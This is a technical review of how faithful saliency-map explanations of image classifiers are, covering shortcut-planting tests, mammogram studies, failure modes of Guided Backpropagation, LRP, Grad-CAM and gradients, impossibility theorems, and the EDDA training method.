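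| What participants saw | Normal classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received the warning and used TCAV rejected the flawed classifier. Saliency maps helped somewhat, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3 even without a warning. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and a hospital would not withdraw a system because its reviewers were undecided. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some explainers and proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on the same problem.

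An engineer might have more success looking at the training images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep for cows in the test images, which had no squares. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one such image and gave no hint of the square.

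Their own method first looks for training images that strongly affected the prediction. For a training image $z$ and a test image $z'$, it compares the directions in which each would push the network's weights $\theta$ during training:

$$s(z, z') = \cos\big( \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z') \big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. If the score is high, a training step on $z$ would also reduce the loss on $z'$. The gradient of this score with respect to the pixels of the training image gives a saliency map of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the map highlighted the square.

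The Grad-CAM map cannot be called unfaithful on this evidence. The square was not in the test image, so no map of that image could highlight it, as Bacha and George acknowledge. A Grad-CAM map of a training image with the square would have been a fairer comparison, and Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that such a map might well have revealed it. The new method adds a way to find such an image, so an engineer can start from an unexplained error and reach the square without knowing that it exists.

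Bacha and George also tested the method on CIFAR-10 by keeping only the most influential pixels of a training image, replacing the rest with an average value, and taking one more training step. When they kept 20% of the pixels, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078, whereas with a random 20% it rose by 0.083. The advantage remained statistically significant up to 60%. This supports the maps in general, but the evidence that they expose shortcuts comes from one artificial square, which is a very easy shortcut to recognise.

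### Controls without a planted feature: mammograms

In real medical images, no one knows in advance what a classifier uses. A radiologist's outline shows where the cancer is, but a saliency map that misses the cancer may still be faithful if the classifier relies on other parts of the image. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, and can hide them. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested whether saliency maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts. The study combined outlines with several controls to distinguish unfaithful maps from faithful maps of a classifier that relies on other regions.

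Jaheen trained networks of three architectures to tell malignant from benign lesions and examined their maps of 1,345 mammograms with cancer. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the lesion in 44% of the dense breasts and 58% of the others. A further score compares the average saliency inside the lesion, $s_{\mathrm{in}}$, with the average in the rest of the breast, $s_{\mathrm{out}}$:

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{s_{\mathrm{in}}}{s_{\mathrm{out}}}$$

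A uniform map scores zero, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. The table gives the difference in score between dense and non-dense breasts, and a negative number means the maps were worse for dense breasts. The adjusted figures compare similar lesions and images. The last two columns show by how many bits the unadjusted gap exceeded the gap for each control.

| Explainer | Unadjusted gap | Adjusted gap | Excess over classifier-free map | Excess over random networks |
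|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 (ResNet-50 only) |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | 0.83 | not tested |

The classifier-free map subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which marks small bright spots. It also did 0.44 bits worse in dense breasts, so the lesions there stand out less. The explainers had larger gaps, which suggests that the image isn't the only cause, but after correction for the number of tests, only occlusion's gap was significantly larger than the classifier-free map's. The networks with random weights showed no gap between dense and other breasts. Jaheen randomised every layer, so the objection about the order of randomisation doesn't apply. The gap for Grad-CAM, and for Integrated Gradients on the ResNet, therefore depends on what the networks learned.

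For another control, Jaheen replaced the lesion with a fill based on the surrounding tissue and measured how much the malignancy score dropped. To allow for the disturbance from the fill, the study subtracted the average drop for regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. By this measure, the networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment, and they were also less accurate there. Some of the maps that missed a cancer may therefore have correctly reflected a classifier that was not using it. A ROAD test supports this reading, since removing the most salient pixels first lowered the score more than removing the least salient first in at least 94% of the images.

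Much of the gap arose because dense breasts had more calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), which the maps located less well than solid lumps. The gap that remained for occlusion after adjustment came mainly from one architecture, and it was no longer significant when Jaheen let the effects of lesion type and other factors differ between explainers. All the images came from one collection of digitised films. Each contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the study doesn't cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

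### From planted features to ordinary photographs

Planted tags and squares are small, visible and separate from the rest of the image, and they predict the class almost perfectly. The evidence in an ordinary photograph seldom has all these properties. A network may recognise a fish by its scales, its outline and the water together, and each may partly replace the others. Some real shortcuts have no particular location. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which could affect the whole X-ray. Saliency maps may also miss shortcuts like this, because in the test with blurred backgrounds the researchers knew where the blur was and the maps still didn't reveal it.

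Good results with planted features are therefore weak evidence about ordinary photographs. Poor results are stronger evidence, since an explainer that highlights an unused tag on an X-ray may also highlight other conspicuous objects that a network ignores. They still don't justify rejecting an explainer for every purpose. Guided Backpropagation failed on ordinary photographs but gave correct maps for Yona and Greenfeld's pairs.

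Planting a feature also requires training a new classifier, which limits what these tests can show about a network already in use. They are better suited to comparing training methods. Researchers can plant the same tag in two training sets, train a network on each, using a new method for only one, and confirm that both networks rely on the tag equally. They can then check whether one network's maps locate the tag more accurately. They would need to repeat the comparison with networks that don't use the tag, to rule out that the maps highlight tags whether or not the network relies on them.

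## Why a map can highlight features the model does not use

In the X-ray experiments, all four explainers tended to highlight the hospital tag even when the network did not rely on it. Planting a feature can reveal such errors but not their causes. Some explainers alter or average the gradients as they pass back through the network, which loses information about how the later layers use the evidence. Even an exact gradient can mislead, because it can be large at a pixel that plays no part in the prediction.

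### Backpropagation rules that redraw the image

When ordinary backpropagation reaches a ReLU, it blocks the gradient wherever the ReLU's input was negative. DeconvNet, an older explainer, instead blocks the gradient wherever the gradient itself is negative, and Guided Backpropagation does both. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out the effect in a small network with random weights, made of one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. For a patch $y$ of the image, the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation both have the form

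$$\sum_i h(v_i)\, w_i \, \mathbf{1}[w_i^T y > 0]$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th filter and $v_i$ is the weight that connects its response at this patch to the class score. The last factor drops filters that do not respond to the patch. The function $h$ is $h(v) = v$ for the input gradient and $h(v) = \max(v, 0)$ for Guided Backpropagation.

Every filter left in the sum has a positive product with the patch, so each resembles it slightly, and the average of many such filters looks like the patch. In the input gradient, the random weights $v_i$ are negative as often as positive, so the resemblances cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation removes the negative weights, so the resemblances add up and the map looks like the patch. Choosing another class changes the weights $v_i$, but the average still looks like the patch. Guided Backpropagation can therefore produce a clear picture of the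 object even from an untrained network.

The effect depends on the small filters of convolutional networks, because reproducing a small patch takes fewer random filters than reproducing a whole image. Nie and colleagues got a clearer image from 64 convolutional filters than from a fully connected layer with 70,000 neurons. DeconvNet also redraws the image if the network has max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small window.

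Training makes the recovery of the image partial because the learned filters respond to some patterns, such as edges, and ignore others, so plain background drops out of the map. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers did this filtering, and the maps looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers above them had trained or random weights. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The input gradient changed considerably, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet hardly did. If the early layers of a network respond to both fish and water but the later layers use only the water, Guided Backpropagation may highlight both.

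Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem in LRP and similar explainers. They also corrected a result from the 2018 randomisation tests, where a bug had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers were randomised. However, the maps really were insensitive to the last layers.

LRP starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. One common version counts only positive contributions. If $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight to neuron $j$ in the layer above, the share that $j$ passes down to $i$ is

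$$Z_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\, w_{ij} h_i)}{\sum_k \max(0,\, w_{kj} h_k)}$$

No share is negative, so each layer mixes the incoming amounts without any cancellation. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same shares:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Starting from the first neuron in the top layer, which stands for "cat", gives (0.7, 0.3) one layer down, and starting from the second, which stands for "dog", gives (0.4, 0.6). Five layers down from the top, the results are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), so the maps for cat and dog are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices converge in this way under mild conditions. On a photograph containing both animals, VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were indistinguishable by eye.

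The proof covers this version of LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop. In experiments, Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in PatternAttribution, RectGrad, DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and versions of LRP that include some negative contributions. DeepLIFT was not affected because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps also stopped depending on the class. The problem does not affect explainers that use unmodified gradients, such as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, or those that use only the classifier's outputs, such as LIME. The simplest version of LRP, which is equivalent to gradient times input in many ReLU networks, is also unaffected.

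Sixt and colleagues suggest the problem went unnoticed because most test images contain only one kind of object. This may also explain why Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did well in the removal tests of Binder and colleagues. If a photograph contains only a bird, a map of whatever the early layers respond to will often cover the evidence for "bird".

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these explainers by interpreting their maps as pictures of the input information that the network uses in its decision, rather than as importance scores. This interpretation fits Yona and Greenfeld's espresso and baboon pairs, where Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. However, if the early layers pass on a feature that the later layers ignore, such a map can still highlight it.

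### Grad-CAM's averaging over positions

Grad-CAM loses information because it multiplies each feature map by a single number, the average gradient over all positions, even if some positions affect the class score more than others. Suppose a feature map has two cells, each with an activation of 2, and the class score is a weighted sum of the two activations. The gradients are then the weights, and each cell's true contribution is its activation times its weight. The table compares these contributions with Grad-CAM's scores before the final ReLU.

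| Gradients | True contributions | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (3, −1) | (6, −2) | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

In the first row, Grad-CAM highlights a cell that the network does not use. In the second, it highlights a cell that counts against the class, and in the third it misses a cell that supports the class.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed multiplying the gradients and activations cell by cell before adding up the feature maps:

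$$L^c_{\mathrm{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution, the class score is a weighted sum of all the cells in the convolution's output, plus a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to each cell is then that cell's weight, so the cells of the HiResCAM map add up exactly to the class score minus the constant.

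Many networks put global average pooling before that layer, which replaces each feature map with its average. The class score is then

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

and the gradient is $w_k^c / Z$ at every position of feature map $k$. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map, as in the last row of the table. Gradients such as (1, 0) cannot occur because pooling discards the positions before the linear layer could treat them differently. Standard ResNets and DenseNets have this design, so Grad-CAM is safe from this error on them if one applies it to the last convolutional layer. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, so Grad-CAM can make the error there, and HiResCAM has no guarantee either.

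To compare the two explainers, Draelos and Carin built versions of a ResNet and a DenseNet without the pooling step and trained them on photographs of 20 kinds of object. They report that the distance between the map and the locations the network used was zero for HiResCAM and from 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class and network. The zero follows from the proof, so it is not separate evidence for HiResCAM, but the Grad-CAM distances show that averaging made a difference in trained networks.

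People would probably have preferred Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's, which are more faithful. Crowd workers compared the two maps for 250 image-class pairs without knowing which method had made each one. For most classes, they judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM's highlights also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM). In chest scans, however, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or body wall when a network had detected a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

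HiResCAM's guarantee applies to the cells of the last feature maps, not to the pixels at the same positions. Sixt and colleagues note that in ResNet-50, a few convolutions at that stage are enough to spread information across most of the 7-by-7 grid. A cell over the water may therefore contain evidence from the fish. The guarantee also doesn't extend to other architectures. On the breast MRI transformer, HiResCAM had a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM under all four fills.

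### Feature leakage from other images

The input gradient neither changes the backpropagation rules nor averages over positions, and it passed the randomisation tests. But Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that it can highlight a place where evidence appears in other images, even if the current image has none there. They call this feature leakage.

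Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other always contains the same square pattern of lines. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed the predicted label. Yet the input gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern.

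Shah and colleagues then made a second dataset with the digit always on top. For networks trained on it, input gradients highlighted only the digit. The pattern was highlighted only in the first dataset, where the digit could have been in its place. Its appearance alone can't explain this, because the pattern was the same in both datasets.

A simple classifier shows how this happens. Suppose an image has two positions, one of which contains a mark of +1 or −1 while the other contains 0. The mark's sign determines the class, and the classifier computes

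$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$$

The gradient is (1, 1) for every image, so it highlights the empty position as much as the mark. This is correct, because putting something in the empty position would change the output. But someone who reads the map as a list of the evidence in this image will conclude that the empty position mattered.

This classifier is linear, so its gradient is the same for every image. A ReLU network could in principle learn gradients that single out the mark, but Shah and colleagues prove that even ideal training need not produce such gradients. They consider an image with many positions, half of which can contain the mark, and a very wide network with one hidden layer. One of the classifiers that separate the classes by the largest possible margin has equally large gradients wherever the mark can occur and zero gradients elsewhere. In an experiment with ten positions,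 the trained network's gradients matched this prediction.

In this simple case, gradient times input would remove the leakage because the unused position contains zero. But in BlockMNIST that position contains the lines of the square pattern, and Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LRP, Guided Backpropagation and occlusion all highlighted those lines. Occlusion uses no gradients, so its highlights suggest that the pattern had some influence on the class score, even though it almost never affected the label. Some of the other methods' highlights may therefore reflect a weak but real use of the pattern rather than leakage alone. Adversarially trained networks showed much less leakage.

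To test gradient maps on ordinary photographs, Shah and colleagues adapted remove and retrain. They retrained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image and another on only the pixels with the smallest, then compared the networks' accuracy. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad classes of ImageNet, keeping the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever less than about 40% of the pixels were kept. By this measure, the maps' ranking of pixels was worse than a random one.

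The result for photographs has the weaknesses of other retraining tests. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the retrained networks learn the same features as the original one. The shape of the mask may also have revealed the class. They got the same results when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros, but this doesn't rule that out, since noise may not hide the mask either. The BlockMNIST comparison is stronger evidence for leakage, but it shows only that leakage can happen, not how much occurs in a typical photograph.

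### Different gradients for the same predictions

A saliency map usually explains the class score, but the prediction depends only on differences between class scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add the same function $g(x)$ to every class score without changing any of the probabilities:

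$$\frac{\exp\big(S_c(x) + g(x)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(S_k(x) + g(x)\big)} = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

However, the gradient of each class score changes by $\nabla g(x)$. This requires $g$ to vary with the image, because the gradient of a constant is zero.

Suppose a network distinguishes fish from birds by the brightness $x_1$ of one pixel, with the scores $S_{\mathrm{fish}} = x_1$ and $S_{\mathrm{bird}} = -x_1$. Adding $5x_2$ to both scores, where $x_2$ is the brightness of a corner pixel, changes the input gradient for "fish" from (1, 0) to (1, 5). The map now highlights the corner pixel more strongly than the first pixel, although the corner pixel raises both scores equally and never affects the prediction.

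This freedom affects any explainer that works on raw class scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this by altering a VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. Afterwards, maps based on class scores highlighted the upper left corner regardless of class, while maps based on probabilities did not change. The freedom also affects removal tests that record the class score instead of the confidence, such as Brocki and Chung's.

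Explaining the probability has a drawback of its own. With two classes, the gradient of $P_{\mathrm{fish}}$ is

$$P_{\mathrm{fish}} (1 - P_{\mathrm{fish}}) \, \nabla (S_{\mathrm{fish}} - S_{\mathrm{bird}})$$

At a confidence of 0.999, the first two factors shrink the gradient about a thousandfold, so small irregularities can dominate the map. Explaining the difference between the two scores, where $g$ cancels out, can avoid this.

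Srinivas and Fleuret's argument shows that networks with misleading gradients exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) raises the possibility of two training runs leading to the same outputs but very different gradients of the class scores. In practice, these gradients often highlight recognisable objects. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose treating $\exp S_c(x)$ as proportional to the probability of the image $x$ appearing in class $c$. Under this interpretation, the gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class, whether or not they help to distinguish it from other classes.

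They tested this idea on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, by adding a term to the training objective that makes the gradients fit the distribution of the training images better. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. When they removed pixels starting with the least salient, the new network kept its accuracy longer than the original one.

To test whether the new network was just better at coping with missing pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret also used its maps to remove pixels from the images given to the original network. The new network's maps did better than the original network's own maps. Greater tolerance to missing pixels can't explain this, because both sets of maps were tested on the same classifier. But the better maps came from a different network, so they could not be a record of how the original network reached its predictions. They may have done better because they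 marked the objects more clearly, and both networks relied on the objects. A removal score can therefore improve without the map containing more information about the particular classifier being tested.

Gradients can also change sharply when the probabilities change only slightly. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a rapid, shallow wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the training loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 10. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made barely visible changes to an image so that its saliency map spelled out a message saying it had been manipulated, while the network's output stayed approximately constant. They trace this sensitivity to the geometry of the network's output function.

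One can also alter the network instead of the image. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes how to retrain a network so that its maps mislead while its accuracy hardly changes. So when a training method uses saliency maps, the network may be able to produce the desired maps without changing which features it relies on.

For explainers that multiply by the input, changing how the image is encoded can change which pixels are highlighted. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that give the same outputs. One receives pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. The other receives values from −1 for black to 0 for white, and its first layer is adjusted to compensate. The two networks have identical gradients, but gradient times input always gives a score of zero to black pixels in the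 first network and to white pixels in the second. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if the baseline is zero in both encodings, since zero means black in one and white in the other. If the baseline is a black image in both, it gives the same map for both networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* counts an unstated baseline among the hidden choices that make saliency maps hard to interpret.

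### Suppressor variables

Sometimes a map highlights a feature that contains no information about the class, and the map is right. Suppose a classifier receives two inputs:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = \text{signal}$$

The signal is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the noise varies independently of the class. $x_2$ alone doesn't help predict the class, but the classifier needs it to remove the noise from $x_1$. If the signal is +1 and the noise is 3, then $x_1$ is 4, $x_2$ is 3, and the output is +1. Changing only $x_2$ from 3 to 5 makes the output −1 and reverses the prediction.

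Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. The gradient of $f$ is (1, −1), so a map based on the size of each component highlights both inputs equally. This is faithful because $f$ depends on both, but it misleads someone who takes every highlight as evidence for the class. For example, a network might judge a lump on a mammogram by how much brighter it is than the surrounding tissue. A radiologist who saw highlights on the healthy tissue might conclude that the network had learned a shortcut, when it was only correcting for the overall brightness of the image.

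In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues built on earlier work by Haufe and colleagues to derive how popular explainers behave on a problem of this kind, with two classes and two normally distributed features whose noise is correlated. Most of the explainers gave the suppressor a nonzero score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports the same result from simulations, where LIME, SHAP and LRP were among the explainers that failed to reject the suppressor. It adds that the size of the effect in real applications is hard to estimate.

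Wilming and colleagues see this as an important limit on what one can conclude from the explainers' output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) applies the point to several practical purposes. A highlighted suppressor does not help a doctor decide what to treat, since changing it affects the classifier's output but not the disease. An engineer may delete the suppressor because it looks irrelevant, and so make the classifier worse.

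The objection is sound if a map is supposed to show which features are related to the class. It doesn't show that the map is unfaithful, because faithfulness concerns only what the classifier uses. Changing the feature and checking the prediction helps to tell a suppressor from feature leakage. Changing $x_2$ alone can reverse the prediction, whereas blanking out the square pattern in BlockMNIST almost never reversed it.

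### What no complete and linear explainer can show

Better rules for computing a map cannot remove every ambiguity. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit for all explainers that are both complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if its map of a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover the input gradient, which is linear but not complete, or Grad-CAM, which is neither.

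The theorem also assumes a class of models rich enough to contain functions with many bends, as neural networks can have. For a feature $j$ of an image $x$, one can then choose any score $\phi$ and, from a broad range, any way $g$ for the output to respond to small changes in that feature. The class contains a model $f$ that follows $g$ near the image,

$$f(x') = g(x'_j) \quad \text{whenever } |x'_j - x_j| \le \delta_j$$

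and to which every complete and linear explainer gives the score $\phi$ for feature $j$. The score therefore places no limit on how the model responds to small changes in the feature.

A single-feature example shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. One model is $f(x) = x$. Another rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires the feature's score to be $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ for both models, yet slightly decreasing the input from 1 would lower the first model's output and raise the second's.

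A feature can receive a high score even when small changes to it have no effect on the output, as happens when Integrated Gradients is applied to the function that flattens at 1. In such cases, it is wrong to read the score as the effect of a small change.

The theorem rules out certain inferences from the scores alone. This matters for recourse, which means advising people how to change their data to get a different decision. If a test uses only a feature's score to decide whether the output would rise or fall when the feature increases slightly, it cannot distinguish two models that behave in opposite ways but have the same score, so it can do no better than guessing between them.

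The theorem does not rule out every way of finding whether increasing a feature raises the model's output. If the model is known to be linear, the sign of the feature's score and the direction of its change from the baseline are enough to tell. One can also test this directly by changing the feature slightly and running the model again, which, unlike blacking out patches, need not produce a strange image. The theorem also does not show how often ordinary training produces the models in its proof.

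*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem for relying on complex functions and suggesting no solution. Its own impossibility result shows that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where individual scores fail. For example, a score for the two redundant fish as a pair could record the effect of deleting both together.

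## Training on images masked by the classifier's own explanations

Li and colleagues proposed explanation-driven data augmentation (EDDA) in 2021 to improve faithfulness by changing the classifier rather than the explainer. It adds copies of the training images, masked using the classifier's own saliency maps, so people don't have to annotate the correct regions. The reasoning is that if a map is faithful, covering the unimportant part of an image should leave the prediction unchanged, and covering the important part should change it. In the experiments, EDDA lowered Drop% in every setting, which counts as an improvement in faithfulness. But with black fill it also raised the deletion score in every setting, which counts as a decline.

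### One photograph through a training step

Suppose a network partway through training correctly labels a photograph "fish". Grad-CAM computes a map for that label, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The head scores 1.0, the tail 0.6, the water 0.3 and the sand 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the training step continues as follows:

1. Black out everything that scores below the threshold. This gives the umask copy (for "unimportant mask"), which shows only the head and tail.
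2. Black out everything that scores above the threshold. This gives the imask copy (for "important mask"), which shows only the water and sand.
3. Classify both copies with the current network.
4. Add a copy to the training batch, labelled "fish", if the network still recognises it as a fish. Otherwise discard it.
5. Update the network's weights on the batch, which also contains the original photograph.

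In symbols, if $s$ is the scaled saliency map, $\tau$ the threshold and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel, the two copies are

$$x_{\mathrm{umask}} = x \odot \mathbf{1}[s > \tau], \qquad x_{\mathrm{imask}} = x \odot \mathbf{1}[s < \tau]$$

If the network misclassifies the original photograph, it trains on the original alone, so there are few masked copies when training begins and more as the network improves. Grad-CAM recomputes the maps in every pass through the data, so they change too. Each correctly classified image needs one explanation and two extra classifications per pass. To limit this computation, Li and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper from June 2021, recommend explainers that use backpropagation without sampling.

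For photographs with several labels, the researchers use a different procedure, with imask copies only. For each class that is present and correctly predicted, they compute a separate map and black out the region it marks. If the network still predicts that class, they add the masked copy to the training data with all of the original labels. For example, if a photograph shows a person and a bicycle and the network still predicts "person" with the person blacked out, it is trained on the masked copy with both labels.

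The pseudocode for this procedure contradicts the description. According to its comment, it masks the salient region, but its formula keeps that region and blacks out the rest, which would turn the imask copies into umask copies. The pseudocode for images with a single label also swaps the two masks, but this makes no difference because both copies follow the same rule and the thresholds in the experiments were equal. The swaps may be mistakes in the formulas; the formula for Drop% in the earlier version also has its subtraction reversed.

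### What each copy teaches the network

The masks stay fixed while the network's weights change, so training on a masked copy only teaches the network to give the original label when a certain part of the image is missing. The training objective doesn't measure whether the saliency map marked the right part, so any improvement in the map would be a side effect.

Training on a umask copy raises $P_c(x_{\mathrm{umask}})$, the network's confidence when given only the salient region, which improves sufficiency and lowers Drop%. Umask training therefore optimizes almost the same quantity that Drop% measures, except that training keeps every pixel above the threshold, while the test keeps the top 15%.

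Training on an imask copy raises the network's confidence when the salient region is masked. This tends to lower comprehensiveness, which is $P_c(x) - P_c(x_{\mathrm{imask}})$. Li and colleagues want the prediction to change when the important region is covered, but they keep only the copies on which it did not change and train the network to give the same answer on them.

Training on masked images can affect the faithfulness scores. Suppose a classifier recognises a fish only by its head, and the map correctly ranks the head above the tail. Training then teaches the classifier to recognise the fish by either part alone, while the map stays the same.

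| Classifier | Drop when only the head is kept | Comprehensiveness of the head | Deletion | Insertion | Ordering gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the head | 0% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Needs the head or the tail | 0% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The ordering gap falls from 0.50 to zero even though the ranking is still as good as any other. A fall in the deletion-based scores after imask training therefore doesn't prove that the maps have become worse. The classifier may have learned to use more of the object, which makes each part less necessary.

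Li and colleagues defend the imask copies by arguing that if the prediction stays the same after the highlighted region is masked, this suggests the map is unfaithful. Training on the copy then forces the network to rely on some other region, which the next map may highlight. This could work if the map had marked the sand while the network was relying on the fish. But the prediction can also stay the same when the map correctly marks one of two redundant fish, which makes the map incomplete rather than wrong. Training then makes the network even better at classifying the image from the second fish when the first is masked.

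The rule can also strengthen a shortcut. The imask copy of the photograph above shows only water and sand. If the network has already learned to associate water with fish, it still classifies the copy as a fish, and the copy enters the batch as a correct example. A network that could not recognise the copy would learn nothing from it, so the copy strengthens the shortcut only in networks that already use it.

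Umask copies can reinforce a map that already passes the test, but they give the network no example that would correct a map that fails. If the map marks only the sand, the umask copy shows only sand. The network will probably fail to recognise this copy, in which case the rule discards it.

The earlier version included an option that favours comprehensiveness. When the network no longer recognised an imask copy, the researchers could add the copy with the label "background", which would teach the network to stop predicting the original class once the salient region was gone. They switched this option off in all their experiments. Using it might have made the deletion score look much better, but the network could also have learned to predict "background" for any image with a large black patch in the middle.

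### The improvement in Drop%

Li and colleagues tested the final version on CIFAR-100 and on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of larger photographs that can each contain several kinds of object. They trained a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 on each, with Grad-CAM as the explainer, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. Their Drop% test keeps the top 15% of pixels, which is about 154 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-100 image. They report similar trends when keeping 30% and 50%.

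The table compares EDDA to ordinary training and to a random explainer, which uses the same procedure but scores each pixel at random. A lower Drop% is better.

| Dataset and network | Drop%, ordinary | Drop%, random explainer | Drop%, EDDA | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, EDDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 96.15 | 95.91 | 82.22 | 63.33 | 61.21 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 93.41 | 93.99 | 88.15 | 69.65 | 69.43 |
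| VOC, ResNet-50 | 53.84 | 75.39 | 42.72 | 77.51 | 69.42 |
| VOC, VGG-16 | 40.71 | 45.28 | 9.01 | 73.95 | 74.69 |

EDDA also had a lower Drop% than three augmentation methods that use no explanations: CutMix, which pastes in patches from other images; MixUp, which blends pairs of images; and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of one image. Their Drop% ranged from 94.80 to 96.38 on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50.

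The largest improvement by far is 31.7 points for VGG-16 on VOC, and the 95% confidence interval around EDDA's score there is small in comparison, at ±3.35. The result for ResNet-50 on VOC is less certain, because EDDA's interval of ±7.50 overlaps with the intervals for ordinary training and AugMix. On CIFAR-100 the intervals are narrow, so the improvement is clearly real, but the salient region alone was still far from sufficient. ResNet-50 lost 82% of its confidence on average when it saw only that region. The earlier version also reported the percentage of images for which confidence fell at all, which was 99.24% before EDDA training and 95.65% after.

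The results for Increase%, here the average size of a rise in confidence, are less consistent. On CIFAR-100, EDDA raised it from 0.35 to 1.32 with ResNet-50 and from 0.25 to 0.45 with VGG-16, but all of these values are very small. On VOC with ResNet-50, it rose from 1.27 to 11.89, but the confidence interval was ±14.57, so the five runs must have differed widely.

The researchers' choice of settings may have favoured EDDA a little. They tuned the thresholds on validation images and settled on 0.5, except for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, where they used 0.2. They also tried introducing the masked copies at different points in training, and chose the very beginning because it gave the best Drop% and Increase%, the same metrics they used to judge the method. The final scores, however, come from separate test images.

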